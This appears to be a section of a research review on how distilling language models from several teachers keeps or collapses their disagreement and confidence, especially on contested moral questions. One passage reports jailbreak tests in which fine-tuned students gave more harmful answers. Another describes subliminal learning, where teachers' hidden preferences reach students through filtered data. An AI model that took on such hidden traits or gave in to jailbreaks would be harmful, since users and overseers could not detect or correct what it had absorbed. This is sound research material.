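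The other results undermine this as evidence that soft labels preserve disagreement. Both students trained on soft labels had an accuracy of 61.76% and an average recall of exactly 25% across the four labels, as a model would if it gave every article the same label. Their lower confidence therefore can't show that they learned which articles divided the teachers. Rescaling after training also accounts for about half the gap in confidence, since BERT's confidence with soft labels was 46% before rescaling.

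The data were also poorly suited to testing whether distillation preserves uncertainty about values. Muscato and colleagues had only 505 training articles with model labels, and they removed every article on which all three models differed, so the students were not trained on the most contested cases. The models labelled each article's stance, so two of them could disagree about what a writer meant while holding the same view of the issue.

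The students trained on human labels did learn the task. Soft labels raised RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 57 to 62, and lowered its average confidence from 57% to 49%. Its calibration error against the majority label rose from 0.04 to 0.12, but this error measure penalises a model for reflecting human disagreement.

Larger models benefit more clearly from training on the whole distribution. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge text. Their main loss was the forward divergence from the human distribution to the model's, with a smaller term for the majority label. They also perturbed the human distribution during training, because a handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of what people think. In the Qwen2.5 results below, lower divergence means a closer match to the human distribution.

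| Task | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, full method | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Summary ratings (SummEval) | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Chatbot preferences (MT-Bench) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the difference. Even fine-tuning on majority labels brought the model closer to people's judgements than it was before any fine-tuning, when its divergence ranged from 1.77 to 4.94.

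The improvement on chatbot preferences depended mostly on the perturbations, which probably helped by making the model less certain in general. Without them, the divergence was 0.831, almost the same as the 0.833 from majority labels. Some of these comparisons may have had only one human judge, and a single vote gives the same target under either method. For the two sets of sentence pairs, which had five annotators per item, most of the improvement remained without the perturbations.

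Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared training on human labels with prompting large models. The models had to predict how annotators would split over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On hate speech, the disagreement predicted by DeBERTa, a small model trained on the share of annotators who chose each label, had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual disagreement, against 0.46 for the best prompted model. On chatbot replies, its correlation was only 0.02, against 0.23 for the best prompted model. Training on soft labels evidently doesn't guarantee that a student learns what people disagree about.

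The prompted models were weakest where people were most divided. Ni and colleagues tested them separately on items where the minority had between a third and a half of the labels. Always predicting an even split on these items would miss the true share by at most 0.17, but the prompted models, averaged over model sizes, missed by 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and the prompting method. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as many strong teachers have been, did worse than comparable chat models in 82% of the comparisons on these items.

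Asking a model to state the percentage of annotators who would choose a label also worked much better than sampling ten answers and counting them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the researchers asked for the most likely human label each time. A model that could correctly estimate a 60 to 40 split should therefore give the majority label all ten times. Still, the result shows that a teacher may be able to estimate disagreement that does not appear in its sampled answers. A developer could ask teachers for such estimates and train the student on them, although the student would then learn the teachers' estimates of how people disagree rather than how the teachers themselves disagree.

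### From labels to free text

All these methods rely on a short list of answers that every teacher shares. On a moral question, researchers could restrict the answers to "permissible" and "wrong", but the teachers may differ mainly in their exceptions or reasons. For example, two teachers could both answer "permissible" to a question about euthanasia when one accepts it only for terminal illness and the other for any competent adult, and the labels would not show this disagreement.

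A Dirichlet distribution over tokens doesn't solve this. The translation student trained by Ryabinin and colleagues can indicate that its teachers would disagree about the next word, but they may differ only on wording. To recover a disagreement about values, a student would have to track positions that extend over many sentences. Nemani and colleagues likewise limit their claims to classification. Separate heads are easier to extend to text, since each could generate a whole answer in its teacher's place, but someone would still have to decide which head answers the user.

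Users may not see a student model's probabilities even when those probabilities are right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's explanations justify one sampled verdict rather than the whole distribution. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has only the text and can't look up the probabilities as a classifier's user can.

The teachers in the image experiments also disagreed by accident, and mostly on images unlike their training data. Models from different developers can disagree on familiar moral questions. A developer can include these questions in the distillation data, so the students might learn this disagreement more easily. Chen and colleagues report that most datasets have only one human annotation per item because annotation is expensive. This is less of an obstacle with model teachers, because a developer can cheaply ask each of ten models the same question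 a hundred times.

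## Experiments on the confidence of distilled language models

Several experiments have tested how distillation affects the variety of a language model's answers and the confidence it states in them. Almost all use factual or mathematical questions and a single teacher, so they provide evidence about the training process but little direct evidence about teachers that disagree over values.

### Variety within one student and between students

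*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) distinguishes the variance among one student's repeated answers from the variance between separately trained students. Ideally, a student varies as much as its teacher does, and retraining gives much the same student. Suppose a teacher answers that euthanasia is "permissible" half the time and "wrong" half the time, and a developer trains ten students from it. Five always answer "permissible" and five always answer "wrong". The ten students together preserve the split, but the developer will release only one, which will always give the same answer.

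Cui and Pei fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on biomedical questions from the BioASQ benchmark and used it as the teacher. Ten students, all copies of the smaller DistilGPT2, learnt from one sampled teacher response per question. Cui and Pei then generated 1,000 responses from each model, converted them into embeddings and compared their spread along a single axis. The students' responses were noticeably less spread out than the teacher's. Raising the teacher's temperature hardly changed how much the students differed from each other, but adding slight noise to their starting weights changed it a good deal. The answer a student learns may therefore depend partly on random differences in its starting weights.

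Cui and Pei argue that a student shown one sample from a distribution learns one of its peaks. This explanation is incomplete, because one fair sample per question still gives the right distribution on average if the student generalises across similar questions. Their formal argument doesn't resolve this. It assumes that the students' average distribution has no more entropy than the teacher's, and concludes that a typical student's has no more either. That follows because entropy is concave, and it would be just as true of students that saw a hundred responses per question. The stronger support comes from their experiments, in which they used the variance of embeddings as a stand-in for entropy and found that the assumption held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

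They also tested whether more responses per question help. For each question, they sampled ten responses each from the teacher and the student, and measured how much each set varied. The student's responses varied more on some questions than on others, and the $R^2$ in the table is the share of these differences that the teacher's variation accounts for. It would be 1 if the student's variation rose and fell exactly in line with the teacher's.

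| Student's training data | $R^2$ | Average variation in the student's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher response | 0.071 | 0.678 |
| Three teacher responses | 0.109 | 0.663 |
| Five teacher responses | 0.138 | 0.657 |
| Five, with variance-weighting | 0.152 | 0.644 |
| Human answers, no teacher | 0.151 | 0.505 |

Five responses nearly doubled the $R^2$, improving the match between where the student varies and where the teacher does. But a student that never saw the teacher's output did as well as the best distilled one. That student varied on some of the same questions as the teacher, probably because the teacher had also learnt from BioASQ's human answers. The extra responses made the distilled students' answers slightly less varied overall.

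Variance-weighting gives less weight to whichever model, teacher or student, varies more on a question. This makes sense if the variation is noise, but on a contested moral question it would discount the teacher because its answers are split.

In another experiment in the same paper, twenty students started from identical weights and trained on the same fixed set of teacher responses, and their answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei argue that their theorem doesn't apply here because fixing the responses reduces the teacher's entropy during training to zero. This seems incomplete, because each student in the earlier experiment also saw only one fixed response per question, and what the other students saw shouldn't affect how much its own answers vary. The measurements also differed, since one compared 1,000 responses along a single axis and the other averaged the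 variance of 20 responses over every dimension of the embedding. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that training on one response per question transfers uncertainty poorly than that it always narrows the range of a student's answers.

Cui and Pei's classifier experiments show a clearer loss of uncertainty, although they interpret the results as showing none. The students learnt only the teacher's top label for each example. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest from map data, a logistic regression student matched its teacher's accuracy of about 72%, but its average entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.41 (in nats, a unit about 1.4 times as large as a bit). With neural networks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Cui and Pei call these differences insignificant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap. Those ranges describe how much entropy varies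 between examples. With 10,000 test examples, the averages are accurate to within a few thousandths, so chance does not explain the halving. Of the five datasets, Covertype was the one on which the teachers were least certain, so in that respect it is the closest to a set of contested questions.

### How the training objective widens or narrows a student

Distillation doesn't always make a student more certain. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that a student trained to an optimum of forward divergence has a higher average entropy than its teacher unless it matches the teacher exactly:

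$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

All three terms are averages over the training data. A student too small to copy its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher.

Training on text is a special case in which the student's average entropy equals its training loss. This may reconcile the theorem with Cui and Pei's narrow students. If a student memorises one response per question, its training loss falls towards zero, and so does its entropy on those questions.

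Reverse divergence usually narrows the student's output distribution. Zucchet and Linderman found that students trained by on-policy distillation have low entropy because of this choice of divergence, not because they write their own responses. A developer could therefore keep the on-policy method and avoid much of the narrowing by changing the loss.

Distillation can leave a student much less uncertain than its teacher. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student on competition mathematics. Tokens with an entropy of at least 1, where the reasoning could plausibly continue in several ways, made up 18.5% of the teacher's output but only 6.8% of the student's. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which the student's first attempts improve but its chance of solving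 a problem at least once in many attempts stops rising. The paper attributes this partly to updates at tokens where teacher and student already nearly agree, which individually teach the student very little but together steadily reduce its entropy.

Problems with several correct solutions are the closest mathematical counterpart to questions with several defensible answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studied a method in which a model acts as its own teacher after being shown one of its own correct solutions. The teacher favours responses that resemble that solution, which is more likely to be a common one. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, training collapsed onto the group the model had slightly favoured at the start. A penalty for moving away from the starting distribution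 didn't prevent this, but reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty kept both groups.

The same thing happened when a small language model learnt to find paths through graphs that had several valid routes. The self-distilled model was accurate on its first attempt but used fewer kinds of route than models trained by reinforcement learning, and the loss didn't show up in token-level entropy. A slight preference for one moral verdict could grow in the same way, even if the training didn't favour it. The risk is greatest when the student's own answers serve as the examples, because fixed outside teachers wouldn't feed the student's preferences back to it.

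### Confidence based on information the student lacks

In some forms of on-policy distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that this makes students overconfident. A teacher that has the solution in its prompt outputs a confidence close to 100%. The student learns to output the same figure, although after training it has only the question.

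In their mathematical argument, the teacher's chance of success depends on the extra information, so nobody can calculate it from the question alone. The best estimate from the question is the student's success rate. The extra information also makes the teacher's responses less varied than the question alone would justify. Because developers choose information that helps, the teacher succeeds more often than the student, so the confidence it passes on is biased upwards.

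The proposed correction separates the answer from the confidence. The student attempts each question several times, and an automatic checker marks each attempt. The share of correct attempts replaces the stated confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt. If three attempts out of eight are correct, the student learns to state a confidence of 0.375. The rest of the training is unchanged, so the student still learns the teacher's reasoning. In practice, eight attempts were enough, but students stayed overconfident with fewer.

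The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on science questions and on tasks that require calling software tools. The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer receives a strictly higher stated confidence than an incorrect one.

| | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 0.307 |
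| Science, ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| Science, corrected | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| Tools, before distillation | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| Tools, ordinary distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Tools, corrected | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 | 0.555 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary distillation raised both accuracy and stated confidence. Their figures show that the gap between the two narrowed, although they claim it widened. On science questions, it shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points because accuracy rose more than confidence. It shrank at least slightly in all eight of their comparisons, which cover two models, two tasks and two distillation methods. The models were already overconfident before distillation, and it mostly left that overconfidence in place. The clearest damage was on the tool tasks, where the student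 stated nearly 100% confidence for almost everything, so its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The correction improved every measure in the table, but on science questions it overshot and left the student underconfident by about 12 points. On the tool tasks, average confidence came within a point of accuracy because overconfident and underconfident answers offset each other, but the calibration error was still 0.228. With a stronger distillation method, the correction cut the calibration error from 0.298 to 0.133 on tool tasks but only from 0.157 to 0.141 on science questions.

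Teachers from different companies would normally see the same prompt as the student, so distillation from many teachers doesn't automatically give the teachers information the student lacks. This could happen if a developer gave each teacher a document listing approved positions on moral questions, then trained a student that never saw the document. The student might learn to state those positions as confidently as a model that had been told what to conclude.

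A student can also inherit overconfidence from a teacher that is given no extra information. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% on algebra problems but answered 44.7% of them correctly. A student trained on the teacher's output probabilities had a confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. The researchers trained another student on the probabilities from a probe, a small classifier trained on the teacher's internal activations. This student had a confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%. The teacher's activations evidently contained a better estimate of its uncertainty than its output probabilities did.

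All these tests involve single answers, whereas agents take many steps to complete a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have largely not tested whether a teacher agent's calibration carries over to a smaller student.

### Distilling confidence labels

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a probe to teach a model to state its confidence in words. They trained the probe on trivia questions to predict whether Qwen3-14B would answer correctly, based on the model's activations just before it answered. The model then wrote 20 responses to each training question. The researchers replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score, discarded responses whose tone no longer matched the score, and fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the rest.

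They repeated the procedure with other labels in place of the probe's score. The table shows the calibration error on new trivia questions from the same source and the average error over three other sets of factual questions.

| Confidence label | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| The model's original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of the 20 responses that are correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
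| Share of the 20 responses that give the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

Without new labels, the student remained almost as badly calibrated as the original model. This fits the warning from Thinking Machines that a student can pick up a teacher's confidence from its text. The choice of label hardly affected the students' accuracy.

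The share of correct responses estimated the model's accuracy on each training question better than the probe did, but it produced a worse student. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it comes from the model's own activations, so a student can learn to predict it from the question. The share of correct responses also reflects variation that the activations don't encode, which a student can only memorise. To test this, they built hybrid labels that ranked the responses as the probe did but took their values from the share of correct responses. These labels achieved about 70% of the probe's improvement on the other sources.

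This is a potential problem for anyone who wants a student to report disagreement among its teachers. Suppose a developer labels each moral question with the share of ten teachers that answer "permissible". Even if the labels are accurate, the student might fail to generalise from them if its representation of a question contains nothing that predicts how the teachers will divide.

The results are also somewhat encouraging, because each student followed the kind of label it had learnt from, even where that label was wrong. A student can therefore learn to state a number that has little to do with its original confidence. Of the new labels in the table, only the share of responses that give the same answer needs no answer key. The probe also needs one, because it has to learn from correct and incorrect answers.

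None of the labels detected errors that the model made consistently. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, when the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the confidence measures averaged between 0.65 and 0.89. If ten teachers make the same moral mistake, a label based on their agreement will indicate similarly high confidence.

### Tokens the student is already sure of

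A student model is often already confident in its predictions when distillation begins, and how well its teachers can reduce that confidence depends on the loss. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined the common method that scores only the tokens the student samples. In the main experiment, the student gave a probability above 0.9 to about 72% of the tokens it wrote, but those tokens received only about 2.4% of the total training signal.

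The reason lies in the formula. If the student gives a sampled token probability $p_S$ and the teacher gives it $p_T$, the ordinary loss changes the token's raw score in proportion to

$$(1 - p_S)\,(\log p_T - \log p_S)$$

The first factor shrinks towards zero as the student becomes certain, however much the teacher's probability differs. Suppose a student assigns "permissible" a probability of 0.95 and the teachers' target is 0.60. When the student samples "permissible", the size of the correction is 0.023. If the student's probability is 0.50 and the target is 0.15, the difference is still 0.35, but the correction is 0.60, or 26 times as large.

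The confident student receives a strong correction when it samples the verdict "wrong". If there are only two possible answers, about four fifths of its average correction comes from the one response in twenty that gives this verdict.

Cao and colleagues replace the formula with the plain difference $p_T - p_S$, which gives both students in this example a correction of 0.35. This change raised the share of the training signal on high-confidence tokens to about 46.5%. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.38 to 51.76, and two repeats with different random seeds gave similar gains. Three other teacher-student pairs gained only one to two points.

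The students also became less confident. The new method moved more tokens out of the highest confidence range than any other method compared, even when every student scored the same text. To check whether the lower confidence was appropriate, the researchers sampled eight answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and measured the student's confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The new method gave more accurate majority answers and a lower calibration error than the ordinary loss.

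The experiments didn't test whether the student's uncertainty matched the teacher's. The overlap between the student's most likely tokens and the teacher's hardly increased, so the student may have become better calibrated without matching the teacher more closely. For a contested question, a developer would need to know whether the student had moved towards the split among its teachers or had only become less sure.

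### One source model compared with several

The experiments so far used one teacher at a time. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, provide the closest evidence on the effect of the number of teachers. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on answers to a broad set of questions and writing tasks. The answers came from a single Llama model in one condition, from four models by different developers in another, and from the original human writers in a third.

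Their main measure is perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model and can't go below 1. They first measured how predictable each fine-tuned model's answers were to the original model, as a sign of how far the answers had narrowed or spread. They then measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted human answers. The figures are averages for the smaller model.

| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity of the model's answers to the original model | Perplexity of human answers to the model |
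|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 8.33 |
| One source model | 1.26 | 11.04 |
| Four source models | 1.38 | 6.88 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 4.34 |

Fine-tuning on one source made the model's answers more predictable and human text harder for it to predict. Using four sources reversed both effects, though the result was still far from that of human data. The larger model also predicted human text better after training on several sources than on one.

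The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The single source was always a Llama model, and for the smaller student it was the same model that the researchers fine-tuned, so that student learned from its own output. A single unrelated teacher might have produced much of the same benefit. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having diverse sources from the wider effects of mixing models with different styles and training.

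Semantic diversity also didn't increase with the variety of wording. This measure, based on the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of sentences, was 0.957 with one source, 0.953 with four and 0.955 without fine-tuning. Like the embedding scores in the hivemind studies, it doesn't show whether a student would give different verdicts on the same moral question.

One of their safety tests comes closer to values, because developers differ in which requests they train models to refuse. The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter model harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. A judge model rated 14% of the original model's responses as seriously harmful. This rose to 30% after fine-tuning on answers from one large model, and to 51% after fine-tuning on answers from four. With small source models, one source led to more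 seriously harmful responses (64%) than four did (40%).

Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models' safety policies may conflict and leave the student's own policy brittle. They didn't test this explanation, and the judge was the same Llama model they had fine-tuned. But the result is a reason not to assume that a student of several cautious teachers will be about as cautious as they are on average.

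### Confidence on questions without an answer key

Some of these findings should carry over to value questions because they don't depend on which answers are correct. Training only on a teacher's top labels discards its uncertainty, whether the question is about euthanasia or types of forest. The effects of forward and reverse divergence on entropy also don't depend on the subject.

Findings about overconfidence are harder to apply to values because overconfidence is measured against accuracy. A developer could instead use the teachers' combined distribution as the reference, adapting the correction of Zhang and colleagues by replacing the share of correct attempts with the share of the teachers' sampled answers that agree with the student's. This would train the student's stated confidence to reflect how divided its teachers are, but not whether the majority is right.

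Calibrating a student on factual questions and hoping the calibration transfers to moral ones would be risky. A probe trained on trivia measures something like whether the model can recall a fact, and a model can recall every argument about euthanasia without that settling the question. Xi and colleagues found that transfer was limited even among questions with answers. On mathematics problems, their trivia probe still ranked responses usefully, but its scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

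A well-calibrated student should also become more confident about facts as it becomes more accurate. But greater ability need not settle a moral dispute, so a student could have excellent calibration on facts and still have collapsed its teachers' disagreement over euthanasia. Another student could give widely spread answers to every moral question only because it was too small to copy its teachers, and average entropy would make it look more faithful than the first. A researcher would have to check, question by question, whether each student is uncertain where its teachers are divided. Cui and Pei's $R^2$ is a measure of this kind, and their best distilled student scored only 0.152.

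## Experiments that pass opinions and values to a student

Two groups of experiments are more directly relevant because they use opinions and values instead of facts. In one, researchers train a model on opposing answers to survey questions, mixed in known proportions. In the other, they give teacher models opposing values and measure how much of the difference passes to the students.

### A known mixture of two groups' opinions

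Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. They compared three pairs of groups and kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with at most a high-school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). They took half the questions for each pair and generated 25 rewordings of each, which gave 1,300 to 2,500 training examples per pair. They made eleven versions of each training set, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples had the other group's answer.

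Data from teachers that disagree would look much the same. If six in ten teachers give the Democratic answer and all teachers write the same number of examples, 60% of the examples give that answer.

The researchers trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers. This is the same procedure as distillation from teacher-written text. Some paths added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one answer over another. Some added GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and training reinforces those with above-average reward. All stages before the last used an even mixture.

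The agreement score is the first group's share of the questions on which the model sided with either group:

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $p$ is the first group's share of the training data, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first and second group's answers. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score lies from 0.5 than $p$ does, on the same side. For example, after SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama-3.1-8B had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification score was 12 points. A model that always gave the larger group's answer would average 25 points over the eight uneven mixtures that contain both groups' answers.

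The amplification scores in the table are averages of the individual results across the three models and three pairs of groups. Covered questions are those whose rewordings appeared in training. Confidence runs from 0, when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options, to 1, when it is certain.

| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, other questions | Confidence after an even mixture |
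|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | over 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

On covered questions, the models amplified the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least. On the other questions, they also moved towards the larger group, but by less than its share of the data, so those scores are negative.

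### Whether the students sharpened the split

When teachers disagree, the meaning of amplification depends on whether the conflicting answers are spread across different questions or across rewordings of the same question. If all 25 rewordings of a question carry the same group's answer, and the groups supply different questions, the student can learn every answer with certainty, and its agreement score will equal the mixture. If the rewordings of a single question carry conflicting answers in a 60 to 40 mixture, the ideal student gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. The majority's answer is then always the most probable, so a student that preserved the split perfectly would count as fully amplified.

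GRPO draws the answer to reward afresh each time a prompt comes up, so the rewarded answers to the same question conflict. For SFT and DPO, Liu and colleagues assigned answers to individual examples and do not specify whether all rewordings of a question got the same answer. The students' low confidence after SFT suggests that the answers varied. A student that had seen only one answer to each question should have been almost certain of it, as the students were when all the data came from one group.

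If the researchers assigned answers to rewordings at random, a 60 to 40 mixture would by chance give the smaller group most of the examples on about 15% of questions. A student that learnt the exact proportions for every question would then average about 21 points of amplification across the eight mixtures. The SFT students averaged 15 points, so their scores are not evidence of sharpening.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. Amplification was lower on every path but still positive, and they conclude that it does not come from looking only at the top answer. However, their second score measures whether the model's distribution is closer to one group's survey responses or the other's, and the two groups responded similarly on many questions. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, a student that gives "agree" a probability of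 0.6 matches the Democrats exactly and receives the maximum score of 1. A student that had faithfully learnt a 60 to 40 mixture would therefore count as strongly amplified on this score too.

Confidence is a better guide. A student that divided its probability evenly between two answers would have a confidence of 0 on a question with two options and 0.57 on a question with five, the largest number in these surveys. The SFT students had a confidence below 0.25, which is consistent with having kept the disagreement. The students on all three paths that included DPO averaged 0.7 or more, which is higher than an even division would give on any of the questions. These students collapsed the disagreement, leaning heavily towards one answer on a typical question even though their training data was evenly divided.

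The DPO loss helps to explain this. It contains a constant $\beta$, set to 0.1 here, that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If a share $p$ of the examples prefers one answer and the rest prefer the other, the loss is lowest when the odds of the first answer have changed by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a 60 to 40 split, this is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which turns an even chance into 98%. If 14 of a question's 25 examples happen to favour one answer, the optimum is 92%, so small accidental imbalances may be why evenly split mixtures produced confident students. Real training may stop short of the optimum, but a developer who turned the votes of ten teachers into preference pairs would be using an objective whose optimum is near-certainty whenever the vote is six to four. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) addresses this tilt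 towards the majority by training a model first to predict how beliefs are distributed in a group and then to write a response that fits one of those beliefs.

GRPO's objective favors a single answer even more strongly. If training rewards an answer 60% of the time, a model gets the highest average reward by always giving that answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO still amplified less because there was little training signal. When all eight sampled answers to a prompt are the same, their rewards hardly differ and training barely changes the model. DPO had already made the models confident, so their answers usually varied little in a later GRPO stage.

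The path with the least amplification therefore also produced the most confident students. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, the students' answers to the whole survey split in roughly the same proportions as the training data, but their average confidence stayed above 0.85 at every mixture. A developer who checked only the totals would rate this path the best of the five, but a user who asked about any one issue would usually get a firm answer with no sign that the sources disagreed. After SFT alone, the totals looked exaggerated, but the probabilities may have been about right.

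Reasoning had a similar effect. In another version of the experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of reasoning in support of each assigned answer, and the models learnt to reason before answering. Their agreement scores then followed the mixture closely, so amplification mostly disappeared, but their confidence was near 1 at every mixture. This high confidence is unsurprising, because the researchers measured it after the model had already argued for a side. They also generated only one argument per question, always choosing the most probable next token. The model may still have been uncertain about which side to argue for, but measuring that would require sampling many arguments per question.

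### Option numbers, and students that already lean

It is less clear that these models learnt opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too, so more Democratic training data usually made a model agree more with Republicans. Much of what the models learnt was evidently which option number to choose. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect. Evangelicals' most common answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered religion questions, so a general habit of choosing higher numbers could look like a religious outlook that extends to new questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training methods handle conflicting answers than about how models acquire values.

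Most students already have leanings before distillation begins. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how a model's values change during post-training, arguing that testing only the finished model gives little insight into when or why it came to express them. Liu and colleagues trained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99, then trained each one further on new mixtures. A second round of SFT brought every version back to balance when the new data was roughly even. DPO on an even mixture left the versions close to where they started, as the formula predicts, because the factor is exactly 1 when $p$ is 0.5. On the path that ended with DPO and then GRPO, four of the eleven Llama versions and eight of the eleven OLMo versions never reached balance at any mixture.

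An evenly divided panel of teachers could therefore neutralise a student's earlier bias under SFT but leave most of it in place under DPO. After DPO, a researcher who compared the student only with its teachers might attribute to the panel a bias that predates training on their answers.

A balanced student may also be easier to sway. The researchers added statements to the prompt, such as a claim that most people give the opposing answer. Among models that had gone through two stages of training, these statements overturned 21% of answers in those that were balanced after both stages and 2% in those that favoured Democrats after both. Direct instructions to choose the opposing answer overturned 58% and 14%, respectively. Only three models were in the balanced group, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because a small shift can change the answer when the probabilities are nearly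 even. A student that preserves its teachers' disagreement only as a nearly even probability may give users whichever side they mention first.

### Values in answers about other subjects

Research on subliminal learning shows that a student may pick up its teachers' values even if the developer leaves contested questions out of the distillation data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard setup, which comes from Cloud and colleagues. The teacher is a model with an instruction such as "You love cats." It writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these sequences and then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is. The student names the teacher's favourite more often than it did before fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning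 data contained only numbers.

A student can acquire a teacher's preference for or against something, as well as its focus on that topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved owls named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers, compared with 0% for students of teachers that hated owls. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%. But students of the hating teachers still gave the trait a higher probability than the original model did. In a separate test, the students' internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the trait by a similar amount whether their teacher loved it, hated it or merely thought about it. Teachers with opposite preferences may therefore reinforce a topic's prominence in the student, even while they pull its preference in opposite directions.

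Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how data from a teacher with one trait changes a student's preferences for other traits. Students sometimes came to prefer something similar but not identical to the teacher's favourite. Experiments with several traits suggested that opposed traits do not necessarily cancel out and can make the transfer more specific to each trait.

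Liu and colleagues found that the effect seen with favourite animals also occurs, weakly, with political opinions in the survey models. For each pair of groups and each training path, they chose two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, covering sentence-completion puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. Each student, a smaller model from one of three families, then learnt from one teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

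On the covered survey questions, the opposed teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 points on average. Their students' scores differed by 3.6, 1.5 or 5.6 points, depending on the student model, which is between 2% and 9% of the teachers' difference. The average difference was in the expected direction for every training path, pair of groups, student model and dataset.

The teachers' preferences for certain option numbers could explain some of this transfer. The puzzles had numbered options, and opposed teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". However, transfer also occurred with the general-knowledge questions, which had lettered options, and with mathematics, where the students learnt from written solutions.

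### Opposed teachers that give the same correct answers

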